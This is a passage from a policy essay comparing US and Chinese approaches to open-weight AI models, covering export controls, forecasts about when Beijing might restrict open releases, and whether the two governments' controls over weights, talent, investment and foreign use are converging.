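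Policy writers have focused on American alternatives to China's open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority because the world will otherwise build on China's. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, which would protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

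When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, he also said that the United States strongly supports open-weight models. The administration has considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. These measures would reduce Chinese competition without giving users an American model to switch to.

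Sharma complains that American laboratories, with Nvidia the main exception, treat open models as a side project. Nvidia helps governments build their own AI systems because those systems need its chips. The Action Plan's call for leading American open models has so far changed little.

### How the explanations fit the record

If national interest drives policy, China will probably restrict access more as its models approach the top. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 led a well-known web programming ranking within a day of its July launch, a first for a Chinese model. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted in early October that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. Two weeks later, the ministries proposed controls on the core technology of any model in the world's top ten, but they also offered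 automatic licences for open releases, so the prediction has only partly come true.

China's strategy is clearer in industries it already leads, where it sells the products but has moved to restrict the technology for making them. China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar equipment at every stage of production and exports the panels freely, but Announcement No. 48 would also control 12 technologies for making them. Beijing restricted battery technology in 2025. The October draft treats closed AI models similarly, since foreigners could use them online but would not automatically get copies. Open-weight models are the exception, because publishing them also reveals much of the technology.

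Kotasthane and colleagues tried to predict when that exception would end. They expected gradual restrictions from about late 2028, after three changes:

- China's many AI developers have shrunk to between five and eight large ones that officials can coordinate.
- Foreign developers depend on Chinese cloud services and can't easily leave.
- Open models from other countries keep American prices down without China's help.

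Of the three conditions, only consolidation was well under way in August. The October draft came two years earlier than forecast, although the other two conditions had not been met. Either officials give less weight to foreign market share than the forecast assumed, or the draft, which still allows large open releases, isn't yet the restriction that was forecast.

The American half of the prediction, that Washington would promote open models where it is losing users, has come true mainly in speeches and company statements. The government's most drastic step was toward restriction. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that the Trump administration seemed opposed to restricting frontier developers in 2025 but changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. America led in both years, but the danger had grown, which suggests that the security concern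 was at least partly sincere.

Some measures also hurt the state that imposed them. The June order made foreign buyers doubt American suppliers while the Commerce Department was trying to win those buyers over. Beijing has held back Nvidia chips that its own developers want, and it risked scaring away foreign investors by undoing the sale of Manus. Almost any policy can be explained afterwards as a short-term loss accepted for a long-term gain, so explaining these measures that way is weak evidence for the interest-based account. Interest doesn't determine whether a government should prefer sales to secrecy, or quick progress to self-reliance. Ideas about security and sovereignty help to explain the choice.

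The wording of the October draft suggests both safety and competitive motives. The ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code addresses a danger that exists regardless of who leads in AI. The top-ten test protects a lead, because it would cover a harmless model ranked ninth but not a dangerous one ranked fifteenth.

Self-interest is most useful for explaining what companies do. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead and keep their best models closed, while Meta built its reputation in AI by publishing Llama, and Amazon publishes Ergo. In China, the start-ups trying to get noticed publish their best models, while ByteDance, which already has an enormous audience, does not. A developer's market position therefore predicts whether it releases weights better than its nationality does. If Moonshot overtook Anthropic, Yang would have a strong motive to stop releasing weights,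 by his own reasoning from 2024.

### Are the two systems converging?

Many observers think the American and Chinese governments are becoming more alike. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote in July that both increasingly treat the best models as strategic assets. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, sees both governments struggling with how to get the world to adopt their technology without losing control of it. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* had already found similar strategies beneath the different language of the two governments' July 2025 action plans. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, attributed both plans to a desire for "control, legitimacy, and influence".

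Both governments now have some control over the same four things:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No general licensing rule since November 2026, but officials can still send letters to single companies | Proposed licences for installing restricted models abroad |
| Talent | Licences before some foreign staff may see controlled technology | Travel curbs on leading AI specialists |
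| Investment | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025 | Review of foreign takeovers, and new rules on Chinese investment abroad |
| Foreign use | An 18-day ban on foreign use of two models, and a say in who gets new ones early | Talks with developers about limits, which the October draft left out |

The US government is also moving closer to American developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "soft-nationalization" and traces it to a 2023 order by President Biden, which used a Cold War production law to impose requirements on developers of powerful models. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, which Zhang observes is odd in a country that has long complained about Chinese state ownership. But the movement isn't steady. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, and the Commerce Department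 soon withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models.

The governments still disagree about remote use. Washington treated a foreigner's conversation with Fable as an export, while Beijing would leave ordinary API and app use outside its controls. Beijing's position suits China's effort to gain users, though Beijing also has less to fear from remote use as long as Chinese models are weaker at hacking than Mythos.

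Each country's law on open release is at odds with its rhetoric. A developer in California can post a model's weights without telling the government, while a Chinese developer releasing listed technology apparently has to register first. Chinese companies still publish far stronger open models, because the best American developers choose not to.

The two governments also differ in whether they name the country they fear. American rules and officials name China. Beijing says its October proposal targets no country, and Global Times defended it as a "necessary step" to safeguard national security, which is also how Washington defends its own controls. In other industries, however, Beijing's recent export control and watch lists name particular foreign companies, including American rare earth firms and Japanese technology firms, according to Tan. If Beijing added foreign AI developers to such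 a list, one of the clearest remaining differences between the two governments would disappear.
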